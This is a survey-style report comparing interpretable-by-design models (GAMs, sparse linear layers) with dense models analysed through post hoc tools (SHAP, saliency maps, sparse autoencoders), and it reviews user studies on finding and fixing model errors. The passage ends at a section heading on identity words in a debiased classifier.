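# Are Interpretable-by-Design Models Easier to Debug and Edit than Dense Models Analysed After Training?

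## The claim and what would test it

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, how a model arrives at its outputs. In one of its two main traditions, researchers build models whose workings people can read directly, such as a short list of if-then rules. In the other, they train an ordinary neural network only to predict well, then analyse it with separate tools. Researchers in both traditions say their approach helps find and fix a model's mistakes, but they disagree about which does so better.

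Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued for readable models in *Don't debug your black box, replace it* (2019), a talk at a workshop on debugging machine learning. Rudin uses "black box" for a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret. She writes in the abstract, "Interpretable models are easier to debate and debug."

### Rudin's argument and the reply

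Rudin (2018) made the full argument a year earlier in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The paper begins by arguing that a perfectly faithful explanation would be equivalent to the black box, so nobody would need the original. Every explanation is therefore wrong somewhere, and the user usually can't tell where.

A second model can reproduce a black box's predictions from different inputs, so matching the outputs isn't enough either. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to COMPAS, found that it depended on race, and alleged that COMPAS did too. Age and criminal history correlate with race in these data, so the simpler model may have used race where COMPAS used the other two. Someone debugging COMPAS from that explanation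 could spend a long time on a bug that is only in the simpler model. More generally, Rudin worries that a black box with an explanation leaves people two models to troubleshoot.

Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. On a project to predict electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger gains and exposed errors in the dataset and false assumptions about where the data came from. This is debugging, but it is one team's experience, and Rudin describes no second team that worked on the same problem with a black box and explanation tools.

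Rudin also discusses an X-ray network that Zech and colleagues found was picking up the word "portable" in the image, which described the equipment, not the patient. Rudin writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. If so, the example is not evidence that either approach is better than the other.

Rudin concedes that readable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that many organisations have no one who can build them. The case for analysing models after training starts from these drawbacks. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already noted that people can interpret an opaque model after the fact "without sacrificing predictive performance". Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, treat this as a guarantee, since the tool is applied after training. They add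 that readable designs tend to suit one task, while analysis tools are much more adaptable. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, observe that industry prefers off-the-shelf models and thinks about interpretability later, so the builders of readable models are always catching up.

Researchers still disagree about how far interpretable designs lag behind black boxes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of language-model interpretability, says that interpretable designs typically do worse on large, complex tasks. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, however, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) think recent designs stay competitive at scale.

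The performance guarantee covers only analysing a model, though. If someone edits the model based on what a tool found, performance can drop, as it can after any other change. Both camps also argue mostly from the properties of their explanations and say very little about how many errors anyone found by using them.

### Models, tools and two different jobs

A dense model is an ordinary neural network trained only for performance. Most of its weights are non-zero, and it has no parts designed to be readable. A small example is an eight-layer image classifier that tells birds from dogs.

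An interpretable-by-design model, or transparent model for short, has an architecture or training method that forces some of its computation through parts meant for people to read. Rudin's one-sentence example predicts arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Transparent neural networks are rarely this easy to read. Madsen and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper that often only one part of the network is readable and the rest is made up of ordinary opaque layers.

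A post hoc tool is a method for explaining or changing a finished model. The boundary between these tools and transparent models is not always clear. Gao and colleagues count a model as transparent if its readable part lies on the path of the computation, so that changing that part directly changes the output. Three post hoc tools come up often.

A saliency map is a heat map over an image. It usually shows the gradient of the model's output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much a tiny change in that pixel would change the output. Rudin objects that the map shows where a network is sensitive but not what the network does with that part of the image. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look essentially alike.

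SHAP divides a single prediction among the input features. For a patient in intensive care, an example from Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023), it would show how much age, blood pressure and creatinine each contributed to the predicted risk of kidney failure. The method replaces feature values, measures how the prediction changes, and uses those changes to approximate the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players.

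A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on a dense model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally. It turns an activation vector x into a longer vector z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), with only a few active entries, and then rebuilds x as x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec. Researchers hope that each entry of z, called a feature, stands for something a person can name and then strengthen or weaken.

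People use these tools for two jobs, debugging and editing. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines a bug as contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that makes a model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors. The paper uses "debugging" for both diagnosing and fixing, but this report separates them. Here, debugging means finding out that a model has a flaw and what the flaw is, and editing means changing a model so that a chosen behaviour changes and the rest stays the same. For example, discovering that the X-ray network uses the word "portable" is debugging, while making it ignore the word without affecting how it reads the lungs is editing. Someone can know exactly what is wrong and have no way to remove it, or suppress a feature without knowing whether it caused the problem.

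### Why a proxy score is not a debugging result

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. In the closest, real users do a real task and the experimenters check, for instance, whether an explanation leads to "better identification of errors". The most distant involve no people and instead measure some formal property as a proxy for the quality of the explanation. Researchers think such a proxy score tracks usefulness, but it does not measure whether anyone found or fixed a bug.

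A circuit is the small part of a network that suffices for one task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits roughly 16 times smaller in language models with mostly zero weights than in dense models of comparable pretraining loss. A smaller circuit is plausibly quicker to check, but the comparison only counts connections and doesn't test whether anyone can find a flaw in the model.

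Description scores have the same gap. In a common version, one language model writes a label for a feature and another uses the label to predict when the feature will fire on new text. A high score means that the label predicts well, but it doesn't measure whether someone reading through thousands of good labels would notice a problem.

Proxy scores also disagree with one another. In *SAEBench* (2025), a test suite for sparse autoencoders, one type of autoencoder rebuilds activations slightly worse than its rivals but separates concepts far better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the suite's measures, and two failed, including Spurious Correlation Removal. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. To compute the score, researchers train a small classifier on biased data, such as a set in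 which all the doctors are men, then switch off the features tied to gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. This closely resembles a repair, yet with 500 features switched off, the score fell as the autoencoder's training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Alternatively, better dictionaries of features may really be worse at this repair. Either way, nobody can infer how good a dictionary is from how well it does at this repair, or vice versa.

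The clearest evidence of the gap comes from Adebayo and colleagues. They planted a bug by putting every bird in the training set against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier scored 97% on backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had certainly learned to use the background. Saliency maps and related methods detected this by one measure, their similarity to a reference map of the background, which ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, where 1 means identical.

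Then 54 people acted as quality-assurance testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw images, predictions and maps from dog-breed models, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. With two of the mapping methods, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With the third, Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the flawed model highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended the model anyway. They rejected a model trained on mislabelled images much more firmly, but in that case they relied overwhelmingly on its predictions, which they could have judged without any map.

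### A formal definition that leaves bugs out

A good definition of transparency might seem to settle the matter without an experiment. The most careful recent one is in Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which introduces Steerling-8B, a language model that routes much of its computation through named concepts. Andreas Madsen and Julius Adebayo, who earlier surveyed post hoc tools and tested them on planted bugs, are among its authors. They start from an attribution, meaning a breakdown of an output into contributions from, say, input words or concepts, and call a model inherently interpretable with respect to it if training secures five conditions:

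1. Nativeness: the parts that the attribution refers to take part in computing the output.
2. Agreement: the attribution predicts how far an intervention will move the output score, before anyone makes the intervention. The gap between the predicted and the observed change must stay within a set tolerance, |Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ.
3. Validity: training has prepared the model for that kind of intervention. Blanking out a word is valid if the model met blanked-out words in training.
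4. Interpretation: the plain-language description of each part is accurate.
5. Coverage: the named parts account for at least a set fraction of the prediction, and the attribution states the remainder openly.

Post hoc tools can fail these conditions in several ways. SHAP can fail on validity, because its substitute inputs may be unlike anything the model saw in training. Saliency maps can fail on agreement, because the model's sensitivity to a tiny change in an input may not predict the effect of removing that input. Sparse autoencoders can also fail on agreement, because their features may help to rebuild an activation without having any causal effect on the answer. Madsen and colleagues caution that their definition does not make the whole model understandable.

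None of the five conditions requires anyone to find a bug. Agreement comes closest because it concerns the effect of an edit, but an edit can do exactly what the attribution predicted and still be the wrong edit, or break something else. When the output is a plain sum of concept contributions, agreement is exact even if nobody has examined the model, because removing a term lowers the total by that term. An analyst would still have to notice which of the more than 33,000 concepts in Steerling-8B's library was causing a problem. Only measurement can show whether steering those concepts corrects the model's outputs.

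### The experiment that would settle it

A head-to-head comparison tests a transparent model and a dense model with post hoc tools on the same debugging or editing task, using the same measure of success. Ideally, the experimenters would plant a flaw in the training data so that they know the right answer. They would have to check that both models had learned the flaw, because two models trained on the same data may not learn the same shortcut. They would also include a model with no planted flaw, as Adebayo and colleagues did, to catch analysts who reject every model.

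Analysts of equal skill would then be randomly assigned to one of the models and given equal time. Each model would need a control group that sees only inputs and outputs. Otherwise a tool could get credit for bugs that people spot from the predictions alone, as the testers did with the mislabelled images. Doshi-Velez and Kim would add a group that works from explanations written by other people. The two models should also be about equally capable, which is hard to arrange.

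The experimenters would measure success by counting the flaws found, the flaws fixed, and the other behaviours damaged by the fixes. The third count matters because intervening on a feature often affects several behaviours at once, as Lee, Liu and colleagues point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026). They also describe a feature for refusing requests that researchers identified on chat-formatted text but that failed to carry over to web text. The experimenters should therefore test each fix on data unlike the data in which the analyst found the flaw.

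Studies like this are slow and expensive, and researchers mostly run weaker ones. Some compare two versions of one model, such as a transparent model before and after a person corrects it. That can show that the correction works, but not whether someone with a dense model and good tools would have done as well. Others study a transparent model alone, as in Rudin's account of the power grid, which makes it hard to know which errors people would have found anyway.

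A third group compares a transparent model with a dense model that has been fine-tuned, or trained further on corrected examples. This is a fair test of whether readable parts are worth having at all, since many teams would try fine-tuning first. But fine-tuning requires no insight into the model, so a better result for the transparent model doesn't show that it would also beat a dense model analysed with saliency maps, SHAP or sparse autoencoders.

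## Additive models and SHAP for finding errors in tabular models

Some of the studies closest to a head-to-head comparison use tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a feature. The transparent model in these studies is a generalized additive model (GAM). The opaque model is usually a set of boosted decision trees rather than a neural network, and it adds up the outputs of many small trees. There are too many trees for a person to read, so analysts use SHAP on them as they would on a dense model.

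### How people read and edit a GAM

A GAM gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. If p is the probability of some outcome, such as a patient's death, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

The left side is the log odds, which rises as p rises. β₀ is a constant, and the training algorithm learns each curve f_j from data. People can read the model by plotting each curve against its feature. Some GAMs also include terms for pairs of features, and people can read these terms as heat maps.

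*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) used a GAM to predict whether a pneumonia patient would die. Caruana (2017) describes a scheme in which patients with low predicted risk go home with antibiotics and those with high predicted risk stay in hospital. The GAM's plot for asthma showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Researchers suspect that asthma patients received earlier and more intensive care, so fewer of them died. The pattern may well be true of the training data, but a hospital that relied on it could send home the patients who most need treatment.

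Caruana says in *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare* that surprising patterns in these data had earlier kept complex models out of use, and that the GAM made those patterns easy to recognise and remove. The example shows a real bug in a medical model, but it doesn't compare debugging methods. Nobody could have tried SHAP on a rival model at the time, because it only appeared in 2017.

Wang, Kale and colleagues later edited the same model with GAM Changer, their program for editing a GAM's curves by hand (*Interpretability, Then What?*, 2022). The model stores each curve as a series of short flat steps, with one number per step, and an edit changes some of those numbers. The user can flatten part of a curve, draw a straight line between two points, force a stretch to rise steadily or delete the feature's effect. Because the model only adds up the curves' values, an edit shifts each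 affected patient's log odds by exactly the change in the curve and leaves the other curves unchanged.

Wang and colleagues worked with a physician to delete the effect of asthma from the model. They call this a conservative edit, since asthma may raise the risk. They also found that predicted risk fell sharply after age 100, to about the level of someone 30 years younger, and they replaced the fall with a flat line. This second edit lowered accuracy by 0.0004. It affected 28 patients in the sample they used for checking, and the model now classified two of them who had survived as high risk.

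A small loss of accuracy doesn't show that an edit was wrong. The asthma patients in the test data probably received the same extra care as those in the training data, so a model that keeps the asthma error may well score better on the test data. The argument for the edit comes from what physicians know about asthma.

### Data scientists and six planted problems

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave working data scientists GAM plots and SHAP. They first interviewed six data scientists about problems in their everyday work, then built six such problems into an exercise with US census data. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 in 1994.

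Eleven data scientists from a large technology company took part. Six, chosen at random, used a GAM with its plots, and the other five used SHAP on LightGBM, a boosted-tree model. The two models had similar test accuracy (0.907 and 0.904). Participants explored the data, the model and the tool in a notebook, then answered ten questions, six of which concerned the problems.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed |
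|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Replaced age with 38, the average, for 10% of people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three labels with the same meaning | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included two features that both recorded education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Cut weekly working hours into four wide bands | 3 of 11 |
| Old data | Asked whether a model of 1994 data would work today | 10 of 11 |
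| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model from 20 misclassified cases | 8 of 11 |

The high scores at the bottom of the table came from questions that an experienced data scientist could answer without reading a plot closely. The other four problems were flaws in the data, and participants made 11 of a possible 44 discoveries on those. That count is generous because Kaur and colleagues credited any sign of confusion or suspicion. They don't break the results down by tool, and nobody worked without a tool, so we can't tell from these figures which tool helped more or whether either helped at all.

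The participants were nonetheless confident, rating their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average. Several saw evidence of a bug but dismissed it. One GAM user noticed that age 38 had the strongest positive effect on income and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." A SHAP user ran a separate statistical test on age, found that it agreed with SHAP, and concluded, "All's good!" They agreed because both reflected the same corrupted data. Some participants also trusted the tools because they were public and popular.

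Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, again randomly assigning each to a GAM or SHAP. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

GAM users answered more questions about the plots correctly than SHAP users, felt more confident and found the task less demanding. Among people who saw the sabotaged charts, GAM users also had less confidence in the model. But the questions tested whether people could read a chart, for example by naming the third most important feature, which is only a proxy for debugging. The survey also recorded whether people voiced suspicions about the data or the model, which is closer to debugging. Few people did, and GAM and SHAP users did not differ in this or in how ready they thought the model was for deployment.

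Three of the study's six authors, Nori, Jenkins and Caruana, also helped write the GAM software it tested. This gave them some reason to hope that GAMs would do better, which makes their report of no difference on suspicions more believable.

### The missing-value bug on its own

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) followed up on Kaur's exercise in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, adding the two controls it lacked. They tested each tool separately and included a group that saw only the model's predictions. They also added LIME, a post hoc tool that explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the opaque model's behaviour around that case.

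Before recruiting people, they ran the task on simulated agents. They drew many samples from the census data, planted the age-38 bug in about half of them, and trained an income model on each. Each agent was a neural network. It received a set of people from one sample, with the model's predictions and explanations for them, and had to decide whether the bug was present. It learned from up to 1,000 examples and was then tested on 250 new ones. An agent's accuracy shows whether an explanation contains the information needed to detect the bug, but not whether a person could use it.

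In the human study, 80 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered the same question. Twenty workers saw each explanation, and another 20 saw only the predictions. All of them viewed scatter plots covering 1,000 people per model, practised on 15 models with feedback, then judged 15 more without it.

| Information shown | Agent, 1 person per model | Agent, 10 people | Agent, 100 people | Agent, 1,000 people | Human workers |
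|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 63.2% ± 2.4 | 84.0% ± 1.2 | 99.8% ± 0.2 | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| GAM | 64.8% ± 3.1 | 87.7% ± 3.1 | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 100.0% ± 0.0 | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| LIME | 55.2% ± 1.4 | 56.9% ± 1.3 | 64.5% ± 1.5 | 75.9% ± 0.8 | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| Predictions only | 57.5% ± 1.4 | 57.4% ± 1.2 | 58.2% ± 2.0 | 67.3% ± 11.2 | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

The agents' error bars are standard errors over three splits of the data, and the workers' are 95% confidence intervals. Among the workers, SHAP and the GAM each beat LIME (p = 0.041 for SHAP, p = 0.036 for the GAM) and predictions alone (p = 0.001 for both). They did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.998).

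This study compares the two tools directly on a debugging outcome, and both helped. The tie is less certain than the p-value suggests, because with 20 people per tool, a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 11 points in the GAM's favour to 17 points in SHAP's. The benefit of both tools also looks larger because the workers who saw only predictions scored below the 50% expected from guessing. Compared with guessing, SHAP added about 17 points and the GAM about 14.

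The task was also easier than ordinary debugging, because practice with feedback taught the workers to recognise one particular bug. Kaur's participants had to notice that something was wrong without knowing what to look for. Chen and colleagues also used SHAP on a LightGBM model instead of the GAM, because the SHAP software didn't support the GAM. A difference between the models could therefore have hidden or created a difference between the tools.

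The agents did better with SHAP in some harder conditions. When the bug affected only 5% of the relevant cases, they scored 81.3% ± 3.6 with SHAP and 58.7% ± 0.8 with the GAM. At 10%, the results varied so much between runs that the difference means little. The agents also looked for redundant features, another of Kaur's problems, and with 90% of the rows affected they scored 99.7% ± 0.2 with SHAP and 71.9% ± 24.7 with the GAM. This may be because LightGBM and the GAM divide credit differently between two columns with the same information. Chen and colleagues did not give redundant features to human workers, so we don't know whether people would have benefited from the extra signal.

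### Why SHAP and a GAM can show the same curve

The tie has a possible mathematical explanation. In the common "interventional" version of SHAP, features become known one at a time, and the method fills in those still unknown with values drawn at random from the data, whatever the known features are. If S is the set of known features, the expected prediction is:

v(S) = E[F(x_S, Z_rest)]

Here F is the model, x_S holds the known values and Z_rest holds the random ones. Suppose that F is a GAM, measured in log odds. When feature i becomes known, its average contribution E[f_i] gives way to its actual contribution f_i(x_i), and no other term changes. The order in which the features become known makes no difference, so the SHAP value is:

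φ_i = f_i(x_i) − E[f_i]

This is the GAM's own curve, moved up or down by a constant. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) prove a general version of this result that holds even when the features are correlated. They also trained a GAM on census data about travel and ran standard SHAP software on it. The SHAP values fell almost exactly on the GAM's curve.

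For example, a model might predict the log odds of a high income by starting from −1, then adding 2 for anyone over 40 and 1 for anyone with a degree. Suppose half the population is over 40, half has a degree, and the two are independent. The average prediction is −1 + 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, and the prediction for someone over 40 with a degree is −1 + 2 + 1 = 2.

Learning that person's age first raises the expected prediction from 0.5 to 1.5. Learning it after the degree raises the expected prediction from 1 to 2. Age adds 1 in either order, so its SHAP value is 1. The GAM's curve for age has a height of 2 for people over 40 and an average height of 1, so the formula also gives 2 − 1 = 1. The degree's SHAP value is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

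Now suppose the model adds another 2 for people over 40 who have a degree. The average prediction becomes 1, and the same person gets 4. Learning their age first raises the expected prediction from 1 to 2.5, while learning it after the degree raises it from 2 to 4. The SHAP value for age is the average of these increases, 1.5 and 2, which is 1.75. For someone over 40 without a degree, the increases are 1.5 and 1, so the SHAP value for age is 1.25.

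Two people over 40 now have different SHAP values for age, so no single curve can pass through both points. SHAP splits the interaction evenly between age and the degree, and neither value alone shows that an interaction exists. On a scatter plot, the analyst sees the points spread out vertically but has to work out why. A GAM with only single-feature curves can't represent the extra 2. A GAM that includes a term for the pair shows the interaction in its own heat map.

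The proof covers SHAP applied to a GAM, but Kaur's and Chen's teams applied it to LightGBM. The proof explains the tie only if LightGBM learned something close to a sum of single-feature curves, which is plausible because the GAM was just as accurate on Kaur's data. Enouen and Liu (2025) suggest this comparison as a practical check in *INSTASHAP*, arguing that people can generally trust SHAP on a dataset if a GAM can match an opaque model's accuracy there. They found a large accuracy gap on a bird-classification task, so the tie may not hold for images.

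The bug also makes a tie more likely, because replacing many high earners' ages with 38 creates a spike at 38 that either tool can show on a single plot. LIME may do worse because a linear fit smooths over a narrow spike. A GAM's heat map might have an advantage with a flaw that appears only in a combination of features, such as wrong incomes for older people with degrees, but neither team planted one.

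Another experiment by Chen and colleagues fits this explanation. Workers had to judge whether increasing one feature would increase a model's output. The true function was the sum of two curves, one for each feature, which is the case where SHAP and a GAM should agree. Workers scored 41.4% ± 6.1 with SHAP and 45.7% ± 7.2 with the GAM, and neither group did better than workers without an explanation. LIME users scored 69.4% ± 12.4. SHAP and the GAM also performed about the same as each other on a task where both helped.

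SHAP software often estimates its values from samples. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, measured how well a sampling version of SHAP recovered a GAM's own ranking of its features. On a scale where 1 means the same order, it scored 0.724 with 25 samples and 0.870 with 500. Sampling error may not fully explain why these scores fall below 1, because the GAM contained interactions, which SHAP divides among features. Someone reading the GAM directly gets the exact curve without having to choose a number of samples.

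### Clear models and unusual cases

Transparency may help people less when they use a model to make decisions than when they inspect it for flaws. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people on Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, but for typical apartments everyone saw the same prediction.

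People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions more closely than people with the opaque eight-feature model, although following them would have improved their estimates.

The researchers then included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added so much to the price for each bathroom. In the first two experiments, people who saw the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who saw a black box. The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment themselves before seeing the model's prediction, and the difference disappeared. It returned in the fourth, but not for people who also saw a warning that the apartment was unusual.

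These results count against the idea that showing people a model's workings is enough to help them catch its errors. They are only weak evidence on whether a transparent model is better than an opaque one with good tools, because the participants who saw the black box received no SHAP values or other post hoc explanations. Those explanations might have distracted people as much as the transparent model's workings did.

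The participants were also members of the public checking one price at a time, not analysts looking for flaws in the model. The researchers did look for flaws, and chose the three-bathroom apartment because they could see from the coefficients that the model would overvalue it. They note that this would have been harder with a black box.

### Editing without a rival, and one comparison

Wang and colleagues tested GAM Changer with seven data scientists who already used GAMs at work, four in finance, two in healthcare and one in media. The researchers recruited them through the website of a GAM software library. In sessions of about an hour, the participants edited a model that predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. They rated GAM Changer 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use, and all seven gave it the top score for enjoyment.

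The study had no comparison arm. Participants said they usually fixed odd patterns by removing features, retraining or adjusting settings, but nobody tried those methods on the same loan model. The researchers also did not test whether the edited models were better.

"Better" would have been hard to define, because the participants disagreed about what needed fixing. Planting a flaw in the model would have avoided this problem. The model gave lower scores to applicants with very little debt, and five participants thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the scores anyway, one because "we do not want a model to punish people with no debt." Another wanted to ask finance experts first, and another kept the trend but smoothed out its bumps. One participant worried that with such a program, people could "just add whatever relationship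 they want".

In a controlled comparison, Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained both a GAM with some pairwise terms and XGBoost, another boosted-tree model, on 2022 survey data from 442,067 people in the US. The models predicted whether someone reported ever having had a heart attack. Both scored 0.843 at ranking people who reported a heart attack above those who didn't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

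The researchers dealt with one serious flaw before training any models. Some features, such as an earlier diagnosis of heart disease, may be consequences of the heart attack the model is meant to predict. Removing that diagnosis and chest scans lowered the ranking scores of all ten models in the study by about 0.05. Finding this flaw required knowledge of how doctors record and treat heart disease rather than a GAM plot or SHAP.

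They then tried to repair a different problem, the gap in detection between men and women. With one cut-off for everyone, the GAM detected 89.0% of men's past heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's, and XGBoost had almost the same gap. The table gives the average gap over five runs and the specificity, the share of people without a past heart attack whom the model correctly cleared.

| Model and repair | Gap between men and women | Specificity |
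|---|---|---|
| GAM, unrepaired | 0.128 ± 0.008 | 0.679 |
| GAM, all terms involving sex deleted | 0.043 ± 0.009 | 0.648 |
| GAM, terms edited and a constant adjusted for each sex | 0.010 ± 0.010 | 0.664 |
| GAM, separate cut-offs | 0.013 ± 0.010 | 0.663 |
| GAM, retrained on reweighted data | 0.009 ± 0.005 | 0.662 |
| XGBoost, unrepaired | 0.127 ± 0.008 | 0.679 |
| XGBoost, separate cut-offs | 0.011 ± 0.007 | 0.664 |
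| XGBoost, retrained on reweighted data | 0.012 ± 0.007 | 0.661 |

The best GAM edit did no better than repairs that work on any model and require no understanding of its internals. The most obvious edit after reading the model is to delete the terms for sex, but this left about a third of the gap and cleared fewer healthy people. The more successful edit also adjusted a constant for each sex. Adding a constant to women's scores has the same effect as lowering their cut-off by that amount, so much of the success may come from a step that XGBoost users can also take.

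As a side effect, all the successful repairs widened the gap between men and women in the share of flagged people who had really had a heart attack, from 0.038 to about 0.07.

The GAM gave a clearer view of the problem because its pairwise terms showed that sex affected the predictions partly through age, general health and smoking. The program also logged each edit so that someone could inspect and reverse it. Both features could be useful to an auditor, but the study didn't test whether they helped anyone find or fix the gap. It also didn't have analysts use SHAP to choose a repair for XGBoost.

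## Sparse final layers and linear text classifiers against dense networks

A GAM suits data in which each feature already means something to people, such as age or blood pressure. A single pixel means almost nothing, so an image classifier has to build its own features, and most modern text classifiers do the same. A deep network builds them in its earlier layers. Its final layer is a very large linear model, which scores each class by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, every class has a weight for each of 2,048 features.

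In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept a trained network's features and replaced its final layer with a sparse one, in which most weights are exactly zero. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, an accurate layer needed only about 20 features per class. They ran most of their tests on both the sparse and the dense version.

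### Fitting the sparse layer

Wong and colleagues fitted the new layer with the elastic net, a statistical method that trades accuracy against the size of the weights. In its simplest form, for predicting a number, it finds the weights β and the constant β₀ that minimise:

(1/2N) ‖Xᵀβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ [ (1 − α) ½‖β‖² + α‖β‖₁ ]

X holds the feature values for N training examples and y holds the correct answers, so the first term measures the prediction error. The terms in square brackets penalise large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

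The last term, ‖β‖₁, is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Its pull toward zero stays equally strong as a weight shrinks, so a feature that barely reduces the error gets a weight of exactly zero. The other penalty, ½‖β‖², is half the sum of the squared weights. Its pull weakens as a weight shrinks, so it makes weights smaller without removing them. It also tends to bring correlated features into the model together. The parameter α sets the balance between the two penalties. For classification, the usual loss for predicting categories replaces the squared error.

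The researchers fitted layers at 100 values of λ, from one so high that every weight was zero down to a thousandth of that. They held back 10% of the training data for validation and chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5% of the best. They describe the 5% threshold as an illustration that others can change.

The table gives test accuracy in percent. "Top features" means the layer could use only its most heavily weighted features, ten for images and five for text.

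| Task | Dense, all features | Dense, top features | Sparse, all features | Sparse, top features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03 | 58.46 | 72.24 | 69.78 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 61.23 | 28.99 | 59.99 | 45.82 |
| Places-10 (ten kinds of scene) | 83.30 | 83.60 | 77.40 | 77.40 |
| Film review sentiment | 91.51 | 53.10 | 90.37 | 90.37 |
| Toxic comments | 83.33 | 55.35 | 82.47 | 82.33 |
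| Insulting comments | 72.72 | 50.00 | 77.14 | 75.80 |

The sparse layers are usually a few points less accurate, a confound that matters more in other comparisons. The "top features" columns show why reading a dense layer by its most heavily weighted features can mislead. In the dense sentiment classifier, the top five features scored 53.10% on their own, close to chance, and the classifier scored 91.28% without them. The sparse classifier's accuracy came entirely from its top five. Places-10 is an exception, since the dense layer's top ten features were more accurate than the entire sparse layer.

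### Guessing which photograph the model prefers

Wong and colleagues then tested whether people could predict what each version would do. They gave Mechanical Turk workers 1,000 tasks per version, covering 100 ImageNet classes. Each task showed five features that the layer used for one class, with their weights but without the class name. Each feature appeared as a feature visualization, a synthetic image that an algorithm adjusts to activate the feature strongly. The workers chose which of three photographs matched the features best. The correct answer was the photograph to which the model assigned the highest probability for the hidden class, whether or not the photograph belonged to that class.

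Workers were right 63.02% ± 3.02 of the time with the sparse layer and 35.61% ± 3.09 with the dense one, while guessing would give 33.33%. When the correct photograph came from another class, they were right 57.33% of the time with the sparse layer and 30.64% with the dense one.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, praised the experiment's design in the Alignment Newsletter but thought people who understood the model should score 95% or more. That threshold may be too high for this test, because the workers saw only five features per class, while the sparse layer used an average of 39.

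The limit of five features probably put the dense layer at a greater disadvantage, because a dense layer spreads its decision across more features. The researchers picked the five at random from features with more than 5% of the largest weight. Part of the 27-point gap therefore reflects how much of a decision five pictures can show. Fitting more of a decision into a few features is a real advantage of sparsity, but an analyst with a dense model could examine more than five features, wouldn't have to pick them at random, and could use other tools.

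Wong and colleagues also used an adversarially trained network, which had learned from images altered slightly to fool it, because feature visualizations of ordinary networks are often hard to understand. The sparse version in this study was only 57.65% accurate. People might find the features of a more accurate, ordinary network harder to understand.

Even a perfect score would have been only indirect evidence that the workers could find a model's faults, because they never learned the name of the class and so couldn't have recognised a feature as a bad reason for choosing it. For example, Wong and colleagues found that an ImageNet model used water as evidence for "snorkel". A worker who saw a watery texture and picked the photograph with the most water could have scored a point without discovering anything wrong. In the apartment-pricing experiments, too, the people who were best at predicting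 a model's output were no better at correcting its mistakes.

### Identity words in a "debiased" classifier

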